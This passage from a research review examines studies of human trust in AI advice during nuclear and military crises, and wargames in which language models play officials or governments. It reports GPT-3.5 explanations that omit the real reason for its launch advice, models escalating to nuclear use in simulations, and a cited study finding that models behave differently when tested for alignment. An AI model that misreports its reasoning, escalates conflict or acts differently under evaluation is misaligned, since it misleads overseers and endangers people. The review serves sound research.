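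Across all five crises, GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than the human participants. GPT-4 also launched more often than they did, but the difference narrowly missed significance under the stricter threshold Tao used to correct for multiple comparisons. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current system would behave.

The finding about explanations may stay relevant for longer. In five of the nine runs in which GPT-3.5 launched, its explanation left out the machine's warning and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Without the warning, it had never launched on the same indicators. If one program in a headquarters summarised another's output in this way, the two would seem to a commander to be independent sources that agreed. Tao therefore recommends training such systems differently and not feeding the output of one into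 another.

### Specialists who preferred human sources

The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the 2025 workshop on AI in nuclear command, had earlier held a tabletop exercise in which participants were much less receptive to machine advice. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, which asked AI researchers and policy specialists to advise a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The US State Department sponsored the project.

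The machines became more important as the game went on. Players first considered whether to put AI into nuclear command, then saw a rival match and try to outdo them. The game then introduced a system that merged data from several sources, a decision-support algorithm that used the merged data, and later an attack on that algorithm. The last round added tools for choosing targets.

Players discounted advice from the decision-support tools and expressed more confidence in human sources. Wehsener and colleagues give no figure for this gap and suggest that further studies measure it. The exercise therefore indicates which source players trusted more, but not by how much. No group received the same advice under a human's name, so players may have been reacting to differences in the content rather than to its source.

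Some players preferred human sources because, they argued, officials learn how much to doubt a person but have no comparable feel for an algorithm. They also expected that a machine, unlike a human analyst, would be unable to explain its judgement. Several others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources. If they are right, the preference for those sources was partly a mistake.

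AI researchers and policy specialists distrusted the machines for different reasons. The researchers asked whether the fictional systems were technically realistic. The policy specialists could not tell, and distrusted systems that were hard to understand. The two groups also disagreed about what "explainability" meant. The researchers took it to mean a technical method for examining how a model works, while the policy specialists took it to mean an expert who could tell them how the model had reached its answer.

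Distrust also depended on what the system was for. Players had few objections to "CasX", an algorithm meant to reduce casualties, but "DialY", which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Many players were willing to leave the systems running during the crisis to see how accurate they were, but not to act on the results. This is a sensible way to build a record of accuracy, though in a real crisis an alarming result may influence people who have agreed to ignore it.

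The exercise probably made players more suspicious of the algorithm, because its subject was the risks of AI in nuclear command and one round consisted of an attack on the algorithm. Players worried that an enemy might have corrupted the data, and the scenario gave them good reason to worry. Wehsener and colleagues also expect that a group of decision-makers with little technical background would have produced very different results, because the AI researchers were the ones who knew what to ask.

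### Trusting the machine when it agrees

Participants in a later European workshop neither generally trusted nor generally distrusted machine advice. The European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future leaders in security policy, brought together strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, mostly from its network of younger members. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups played the same nuclear crisis three times on a prototype simulator.

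In the first round, the groups had ordinary intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussions. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added software that warned of points where bias might enter a decision but did not recommend what to do. The groups then compared the three outcomes and discussed where their judgement might have gone wrong.

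Participants reported that they welcomed the machine's output when it fitted their existing beliefs and tended to set it aside when it didn't. One said that it "confirmed what we were already thinking". Another complained of not knowing what the system was "optimising for". Pogrebna and Paul call AI a "bias modulator" because it may strengthen a group's overconfidence or expose an unexamined assumption.

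This finding comes from what people said about themselves and about leaders in general. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how often groups followed advice that matched or contradicted their views, and they did not set out to test the accuracy of any model. People who have just spent a day discussing bias may also be quick to see it in their own behaviour.

The order of the rounds makes the effect of the warnings hard to judge. Every group used the warning software last, after playing the same crisis twice. If a group made calmer decisions in round three, the software might have helped, or the players might have remembered how the crisis developed, become used to the deepfakes, or grown tired. Researchers could assign the six possible orders to different groups, but players who had seen the bias warnings would still remember them in later rounds. A cleaner design would give each group only one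 version, though it would require three times as many groups.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Experiments outside nuclear crises have been larger and better controlled. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from a 2022 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). They used only people from that study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university, to make the two groups more alike.

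Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft. Parts of the picture were hidden, and they had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. Once they answered, they usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either an AI or, unlike in Tao's experiment, a human analyst. It was right or wrong at random and came with a note that the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still in training.

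Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These are shares of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

The human adviser had almost the same influence as the AI. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice. The public did so 12.1 and 11.1 per cent of the time, and neither difference is statistically significant. People who followed the machine's bad advice therefore did so mostly because they were willing to take advice from anyone. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 per cent) as for one still in training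 (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading, because they counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, and they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Five easier rounds for 236 cadets, with AI advice in four ninths of them, make about 524 trials, which is close to the published total of 516. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted the first answer only about half the time, and excluding the cases of agreement would have left about 260 trials. Many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice may therefore have been right already and had nothing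 to change.

The comparison between cadets and the public is sounder, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77 per cent, so the public had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

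### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest of these studies used a much more realistic machine. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler set out to compare AI-assisted targeting with traditional intelligence work. The resulting paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

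*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the investigators, summarises the results. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

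The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog under the title *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). According to a reader's comment on the post, the extra data appeared in the second experiment. If the first experiment had none, the comparison between little and much information also compares two sets of people, which makes it weaker than the comparison between human and machine sources within each experiment.

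These results seem to contradict the reports of 20-second checks on targets from Israel's Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept, but both accounts could be true. The experiment compared approval of machine and human recommendations, while the reports concern how long officers spent checking each target. An officer could approve targets recommended by a machine less often than those recommended by a person and still check them too quickly. A unit working through a long list of targets, under standing orders to trust the system, may also behave differently from people answering a survey.

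Lower approval of the system's strikes counts as aversion only if the system deserves as much trust as the officers. If it makes more errors than they do, approving fewer of its strikes is good judgement.

### A machine that made no detectable difference

In one experiment, Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored the machine's advice altogether. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a gun with a mouse and were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by object-recognition software.

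Whether the stranger held a weapon or a harmless item, such as a camera, affected how often cadets made the right decision. The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. A president cannot check a missile warning by direct observation, so this result applies best to cases in which people have good evidence of their own. With 81 participants, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

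### What could reconcile the results

Part of the conflict comes from what each study compared.

| Study | Who received the advice | Same advice from a human? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | 113 people, mostly non-experts | No | More launches after a false warning from a reliable machine |
| Wehsener and colleagues | AI and policy specialists | No | More stated confidence in human sources |
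| Pogrebna and Paul | Security and technology specialists | No | Reported trust depended on agreement |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Yes | Machine and human advice had similar influence |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Yes | Fewer strikes approved on machine advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | No | No detectable effect of right or wrong labels |

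Tao found that a machine's warning can mislead people who would otherwise have held back. In the Israeli experiment, a machine persuaded people less than a human did. These findings are compatible because only the Israeli experiment compared a machine adviser with a human one. Tao's crisis had no human adviser, and a false warning from a trusted human might have produced even more launches.

The effect of machine advice also depends on what the machine recommends. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear decision-making, argues that AI advice may systematically push leaders towards aggression. It did push people that way in Tao's experiment, but the machine was recommending an attack. In the Israeli experiment, people who distrusted the machine approved fewer strikes. Neither experiment included a machine that wrongly reported no threat while other evidence pointed to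 an attack. People who trusted such a machine too much would fail to act. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, and their design could not measure it.

Expertise probably explains some of the remaining differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Several of the others paid online workers to do tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. But experts on familiar tasks also have more reason to check the answers, so the pattern could be due to effort as much as knowledge. A study from the National Intelligence University (2023) also suggests that expertise matters.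 People who considered themselves non-experts were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. Self-described experts were reluctant to engage with more sophisticated systems, even though experienced professionals were more accurate with AI that gave better explanations.

Knowledge of AI may affect how much people trust its advice, separately from their knowledge of the task. Horowitz and Kahn proposed that people who know least about AI are averse to it, people who know a little trust it too much, and the bias levels off among those who know more. A short briefing could therefore lead a wary minister to trust AI too much. The cadets had academic training and the specialists had experience, so their reactions don't show how a president with no background in AI or the task would react.

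The machine's record had a large effect in Tao's experiment, where one failure during practice removed most of the extra launches. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the same tendency more widely: people made more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a particular problem for nuclear warning systems. Such a system may go for years without a serious alarm, so its operators learn to trust it when it is silent but have almost no experience of whether its alarms are reliable. Exercises can supply false alarms, but if nearly every alarm in an exercise is false, operators may learn to ignore a real one.

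Higher stakes could make people either more wary of machine advice or more reliant on it. The Israeli participants became more wary of the machine when more civilians were at risk, and the specialists in the 2023 exercise objected most to a tool that dealt with escalation itself. Yet in Tao's experiment, where the stakes were nuclear war, almost a third of the people with a reliable machine launched a strike when it advised one. Their survey answers had no real consequences, which may have made them less careful. Tao also points out that stress, time pressure and heavy mental load can make people rely on machines more, so a real crisis could increase both their caution and their dependence.

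Explanations seem to raise trust, but more trust helps only when the machine is right. The Israeli result shows that extra information can close the gap between human and machine advisers. Testing whether people also use that information to catch mistakes would require a version of the study with deliberately wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can encourage misplaced trust among people with little background in AI. Tao's GPT-3.5 runs show that a fluent explanation may also leave out the real reason for the advice.

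The European participants' habit of trusting a machine that agrees with them is partly reasonable, even though it looks like bias. Suppose Aldria's president is 80 per cent sure that Corvan's launchers are going to an exercise, and consults a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time whichever answer is true. If the machine also reports an exercise, the president should become about 94 per cent sure. If it reports an attack, the president should drop to 50 per cent, because the report is as strong as the earlier evidence for an exercise. The machine is therefore much more likely to be right when it agrees with the president than when it disagrees.

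The machine's disagreement should shift the president's estimate by 30 points, and its agreement by only 14. A president who stays at 75 per cent after the machine reports an attack is giving it too little weight, and one who falls to 20 per cent is giving it too much. To measure this in a nuclear game, researchers would have to tell players how often the machine has been right and ask each of them for an estimate before and after its advice. Kahn and colleagues recorded answers this way for pictures of aircraft, and the same method would work with missile launchers.

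## The same game played by experts and by language models

Measuring rare outcomes such as nuclear use can take thousands of human players, and language models seem to offer a solution. According to League and Dawson, AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play a few dozen. But a simulated official can replace a real one only if the two behave alike, and the obvious test is to give both the same game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human vs. Machine*, using an invented crisis between the United States and China. The team included Jacquelyn Schneider, who had also worked on the International Crisis Wargame.

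### A carrier group near Taiwan

The game is set in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has held exercises that resemble an invasion, and an American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia keep passing dangerously close to the American ships. When a helicopter takes security staff to a destroyer with a mechanical fault, the militia shoots at it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander does not fire back.

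The players are six deputy cabinet officials who advise the president. The president has given them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. The fleet's commander wants permission to use a new AI defence system, which can choose targets and fire on its own.

In move one, each team describes the outcome it wants and ticks any of seven orders. Four concern when to shoot, from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. The other three set whether the AI chooses targets and fires, chooses targets for a person to fire at, or does neither. The experiment varies the AI system's accuracy in tests (70–85 or 95–99 per cent) and its crew's training (basic or extensive).

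Move two starts from the same point whatever the team recommended. The president has switched the system on, and a destroyer has killed Chinese militia members. Some teams then learn that China is taking control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others learn that it has withdrawn its boats and called for calm. Teams can select any of 14 responses, which include diplomacy, cyber operations, calling up reserves and invasion, but not nuclear weapons.

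Lamparth and colleagues compared 107 people in 21 teams with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in their October 2024 conference paper. The latest version of the study adds GPT-4o and raises the number of people to 214, in 48 teams, although the simulated players are still based on the backgrounds of the first 107. The human players came from universities, the military, intelligence agencies and government.

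### One model writing six parts

A single model simulated all six officials on a team. It received the briefing, the players' backgrounds and an instruction to imitate a human team as accurately as possible. It wrote the whole discussion, about 1,050 words per move, and then filled in the team's form. Ten simulated teams played all eight combinations of the treatments, for a total of 80 games per model.

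Lamparth and colleagues counted a model as matching the experts on an action if the two did not differ statistically significantly in how often they chose it. They also labelled each action as aggressive or de-escalatory and checked whether teams behaved consistently from one move to the next. The table gives the results from the latest version.

| Players | Actions that matched the experts (of 21) | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a restrained move one |
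|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

Some of the matches between human and simulated teams could hide large differences. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference on an action that about half of them choose is significant only if it reaches about 18 percentage points. With 21 human teams, it must reach about 24 points. The mismatches are more trustworthy, because 21 tests would produce only about one false difference by chance, and GPT-4 differed from the experts on 11 actions.

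In the conference paper, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 matched them on eight. These counts later rose to 16 and ten, even though adding human teams should reveal more differences. The rise suggests that the added experts chose somewhat differently from the first group, or that the analysis changed.

In that first comparison, both models ordered the ships to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 also let the AI system fire by itself more often than the experts did, while GPT-4 tended to let it choose targets for a person to fire at. In move two, both models chose to raise defence production and offer economic incentives more often than the experts did.

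The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 and to call up civilian reserves 52 points more often. GPT-4 chose a defensive military response 42 points more often. A researcher's conclusions about American officials would therefore depend on which model played them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites a similar experiment outside wargaming, in which different models gave significantly different answers when given the same description of a person.

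Lamparth and colleagues found the models more willing than people to escalate in move one, but saw no clear pattern in move two. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of games between models, oversimplifies this comparison by summarising it as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people. The measure of aggression also depends heavily on which responses are labelled aggressive, and Lamparth and colleagues call these labels subjective. In move two, 12 of the 14 responses count as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, which helps explain why even most of the restrained human teams became "aggressive" in that move.

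### Pacifists and sociopaths made the same choices

Wargame researchers often want to know how players' backgrounds affect their decisions. Lamparth and colleagues varied the simulated players' ages, genders and careers, and found no significant effect on any action. They then described all the players on a team as "strict pacifists" or all as "aggressive sociopaths", which also had no significant effect in either move for any model. With 80 games per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more, but a team of pacifists and a team of sociopaths ought to differ by more than that on whether to fire at a boat.

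The simulated discussions were implausibly polite. In the published samples, each official spoke about once, stated a preference and largely agreed with the others. In one, GPT-3.5's officials said they would return to some of the options but didn't. Lamparth and colleagues call this politeness "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions. The format probably contributed to the politeness, since a 1,050-word discussion leaves each official only about 175 words. But *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) describes a similar problem in conversations between simulated people, who agreed even when their survey answers showed opposed views and little openness to persuasion.

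These discussions still affected the decisions. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated a discussion before choosing, they became more aggressive and so closer to the experts. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer. All three models selected more actions than people did. Lamparth and colleagues settled on three blocks of about 350 words after seeing these comparisons, so some of the agreement with the experts may come from choosing a favourable setting.

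The researchers also tested the effect of the president's three priorities by removing them from the briefing. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often with the priorities than without them, although one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 was 24 points less likely to choose each of two orders to hold fire when it had the priorities. Both responses are defensible because protecting Americans was the first priority. No human team played without the priorities, so the test cannot show whether experts would have reacted the same way.

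### Why a matching average is not enough

Suppose twenty human cabinets play the Aldrian crisis. Ten consist of hawks, who always scatter the bombers, and ten of doves, who never do. A model simulates the same twenty cabinets, but each simulated cabinet scatters its bombers half the time, whether its members are hawks or doves. The average rate of scattering is 50 per cent in both sets of games. If Aldria then elects a hawkish government, the true rate rises to 100 per cent, while the model still predicts 50.

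The experts seem to have had lasting dispositions of this kind, since human teams that were restrained in move one were 29 points less likely than the others to be aggressive in move two. The gap was 26 points for GPT-4, but only 13 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions but had the smallest gap, so the best stand-in for the experts depends on the measure.

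Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* cites evidence that simulated populations can match average human opinions while varying far less than real populations do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups, which found that models misrepresented the groups and understated the differences within them. A simulated wargame might therefore lack the lone minister who objects to a strike or insists on one.

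*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups by rerunning three foreign-policy experiments from 2022 with simulated versions of 771 human groups. Some groups were made up of equals, and others had a leader who decided after hearing from advisers. Each member had its own GPT-4o agent, so one model didn't write everyone's lines. The agents could read the group's chat, contribute or stay silent, and then decide in private.

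The treatment shifted people's and models' answers in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about one time in nine, and the published results may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The closest match was on a choice about an epidemic, where both took more risks when the options were described in terms of lives lost. Simulated members disagreed with one another about as much as real ones on this task. On the other two tasks, which concerned an adversary's intentions and its proposals, their answers varied less than those of real members.

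In one of those tasks, participants judged whether an incident was a hostile act. Groups of human equals saw more hostility when the incident had killed people, but deaths had no clear effect on the judgments of simulated equals. In the transcripts, the simulated equals focused on the phrase "without further information", agreed that they needed more information, and gave less weight to the deaths.

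In the individual experiments, Zhu and colleagues also ran 108 checks on whether traits such as ideology or personality changed how people responded to a treatment. The human data showed six such effects and the simulated data eleven, but no effect appeared in both. Chance alone would produce about five in each set, so there may have been few real effects. The study gives no evidence that the model can identify who will respond to a treatment.

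### Newer models in other games

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, and the closest later comparison used different games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, on four simulations that American business students had already played. One concerned the United States, China and Taiwan. Each student group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action in each round.

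The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, but in only 16 to 33 per cent of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. In the second round, the models therefore did little or no better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models and people adapt differently as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation is the study's design. The students discussed the results of round one before making their next choices, while the published prompt had one model decide for every actor in both rounds at once, so no model could react to what the students had done. The number of decisions also implies that only one group of students played each actor, and a second group might have agreed with the first only half the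 time.

### A Russian side run by ChatGPT

In November 2025, researchers at George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game as a test of the AI, not an evaluation of NATO's decision-making or a training event. The participants' decisions gave the AI something to respond to.

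The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. In a typical turn, the attachés had thirty minutes to agree on a NATO response by majority. If they failed, NATO took no joint action, though individual countries could still act. The model then made a single decision for Russia, which could combine military, diplomatic, economic and media measures. A game master checked it for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

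The institute let the model choose Russia's moves rather than scripting them. Its prompt gave different weights to parts of the Russian state, with Vladimir Putin's regime weighted most heavily. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's did if diplomatic criticism grew. The model also had to consider an escalation penalty, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Averaging can understate a serious danger. If each risk were scored from 0 to 1, an action with a 0.9 risk of NATO retaliation and no other risk would get a penalty of only 0.3.

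When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some of the attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the argument in public.

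### Credible to whom?

After the game, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model's behaviour. They recognised its mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations as typical of Russia. Their most consistent criticism was that it was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader through a private channel or reacted out of proportion, and one specialist said the Kremlin is not always so logical and measured.

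Wolfe attributes the model's caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not how Putin takes risks. The prompt also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and this omission may have made the model less aggressive. The model's caution is therefore weak evidence of how it would act under other instructions, and no evidence of whether Russia would make nuclear threats.

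Other failures were harder to blame on the prompt. The model offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It cited a maritime safety convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for one. It also proposed an Arctic environmental conference that served no clear Russian goal.

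Some participants felt that the pressure rose whatever NATO did. The small changes in the weights may explain this, but a single game is not enough to tell whether the model would have acted differently against a more restrained or more forceful NATO. It was hard to tell why the model chose each action, because its short explanations described what a move would achieve but not which alternatives it had rejected. RAND's analysts could look up the rule behind a decision by one of their programmed Soviet leaders, whereas readers of ChatGPT's explanations cannot be sure that it even used the weights.

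Wolfe concludes that the AI performed well at creating the difficult choices a human team would produce, but no human team played Russia for comparison. The judges also knew they were assessing a machine. They could say whether its moves resembled Russia's past behaviour, but not whether Russia would make them, and Wolfe concedes that checking the moves' accuracy remains "inherently difficult". Proud Prophet had the same problem when Americans played the Soviet Union.

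### Stand-in, opponent or adviser

A model can stand in for human players, act as their opponent, or give a sample of what a future AI adviser might recommend. Success in one of these roles is little evidence of success in the others. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, told their models to imitate a human team, but concluded that policymakers should be cautious about following AI recommendations. The caution may be sensible, but they did not ask the models for recommendations. When GPT-3.5 fired at the militia boats, it was simulating what six American officials would do, and it might have advised the president differently.

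To justify using a model in place of human players, researchers would need to show that it predicts people's behaviour in unseen games. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes checking simulated participants against human findings one hypothesis at a time. For a crisis game, the checks should cover the effects of treatments, the spread of decisions and the influence of players' backgrounds. Researchers also need a human baseline for the model's errors. Lamparth and colleagues could measure how well their first 21 teams predict the other 27, and whether a model predicts them as well.

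Even then, the model would have been shown to work only in games that people had also played. The US-China study included no nuclear weapons in its menu of actions, so it cannot show whether models imitate people's nuclear decisions. It is safer to try many treatments on simulated players and then test the promising ones on people, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. They also found that adding simulated answers to a small, unrepresentative human sample is a poor way to correct it. In 120,000 trial draws, doing so reduced the error only 41 per cent of the time and increased it on average.

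An opponent in a game meant to train officers has to respond to their moves and present them with realistic problems, but it does not have to behave like the average player. Researchers could test whether a model can do this by having human experts play Russia in some games and the model in others, then asking judges to rate the moves without knowing who made them. They could also give ChatGPT the attachés' recorded decisions a hundred times, then change one decision and see whether Russia's reply changes. Using a model to forecast a real adversary requires more evidence, such as correct predictions about crises that happened after its training ended. Panda and Reddie prefer a more modest role for models, helping human players think through the adversary's likely responses.

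If the model stands in for a future adviser, disagreement with human experts is not necessarily a fault, because its advice may be better. League and Dawson argue that governments would benefit from knowing what their own and their rivals' models tend to recommend. Researchers would have to test the model a government plans to use, with the instructions and documents it would have in use, and ask it to advise instead of to imitate people. They would also need to vary the wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does some of this by repeating its scenarios, shuffling the order of the answers and adding a sentence that frames an otherwise identical crisis differently. Models may also answer differently when they are being tested, the problem named in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

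Researchers also need to know how often presidents follow the model's advice. Suppose a model tells Aldria's president to scatter the bombers in 60 per cent of runs. If half the presidents who would otherwise have waited follow that advice, it changes the decision in 30 per cent of those cases. If one in ten follows it, it changes the decision in 6 per cent. Games played by the model alone cannot show what share of presidents would follow its advice.

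## Games played by language models alone

A game without human players can show how a model behaves when it acts as a government, and how easily that behaviour changes. The best-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design and repeat part of it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In the original study, a single model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, and a language model summarised the results. Scores ranged from −2 for actions such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, running each simulation ten times. All five escalated early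 on and none later de-escalated. In rare cases the escalation ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

On this scale a nation could open peace talks thirty times, launch one nuclear strike and still score zero, so average scores depend heavily on a few extreme runs. They also depend on the prompt and the model's settings. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral situation with a small open model, Mistral-7B. When they added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted, the average score fell by 57 per cent. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

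With the extra words, the number of nuclear actions across ten games fell from about six to none, although all six could have come from one or two games. The study did not measure whether nations still achieved their objectives, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. But if 50 words can halve a model's escalation, careless wording might increase it.

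### Two invented superpowers

*AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026, uses two nations instead of eight and records much more of the models' reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army.

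Each turn begins with reflection, in which both models assess the crisis, the opponent's honesty and their own judgement. They then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, each model declares what it intends to do (the signal) and chooses what it will do (the action), which may differ from the signal. Each chooses its action without being shown the other's for that turn. The actions come from an escalation ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne assigned each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only descriptions of the options.

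The model that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne also built in accidents: once a model chose any nuclear option, even announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace its choice with one up to three steps higher. Only that model was told that the change was an accident.

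Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or withdrawal.

### What the 95 per cent counts

The figure means that at least one side reached 450 or higher on the ladder in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The value 450 stands for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, but some higher values stand for threats. At 850 a government threatens the enemy's cities, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had crossed the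 nuclear threshold. If these came from three different games in which neither side went on to use a nuclear weapon, the true figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81 per cent.

Accidents could also lead to nuclear use. A model that chose to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, at 175 on the escalation scale, was three steps below a nuclear strike. The 46 accidents, spread over 18 games, produced two of the three strategic wars. In those two games GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 and 950, and the program raised both to 1,000, the level of strategic war. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic war. Payne does not say how many of the other moves to nuclear use were accidental.

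*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the discussion website LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only cause escalation and that Payne's totals count them as the models' choices. The objection is fair, but accidents cannot explain the whole result, because the models' written reasons show all three deliberately choosing nuclear strikes. Anyone could recount Payne's published results without the accidents, but the accidents would still have affected later turns, because no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents read accidents as aggression. Removing that effect would require new games with the accidents switched off.

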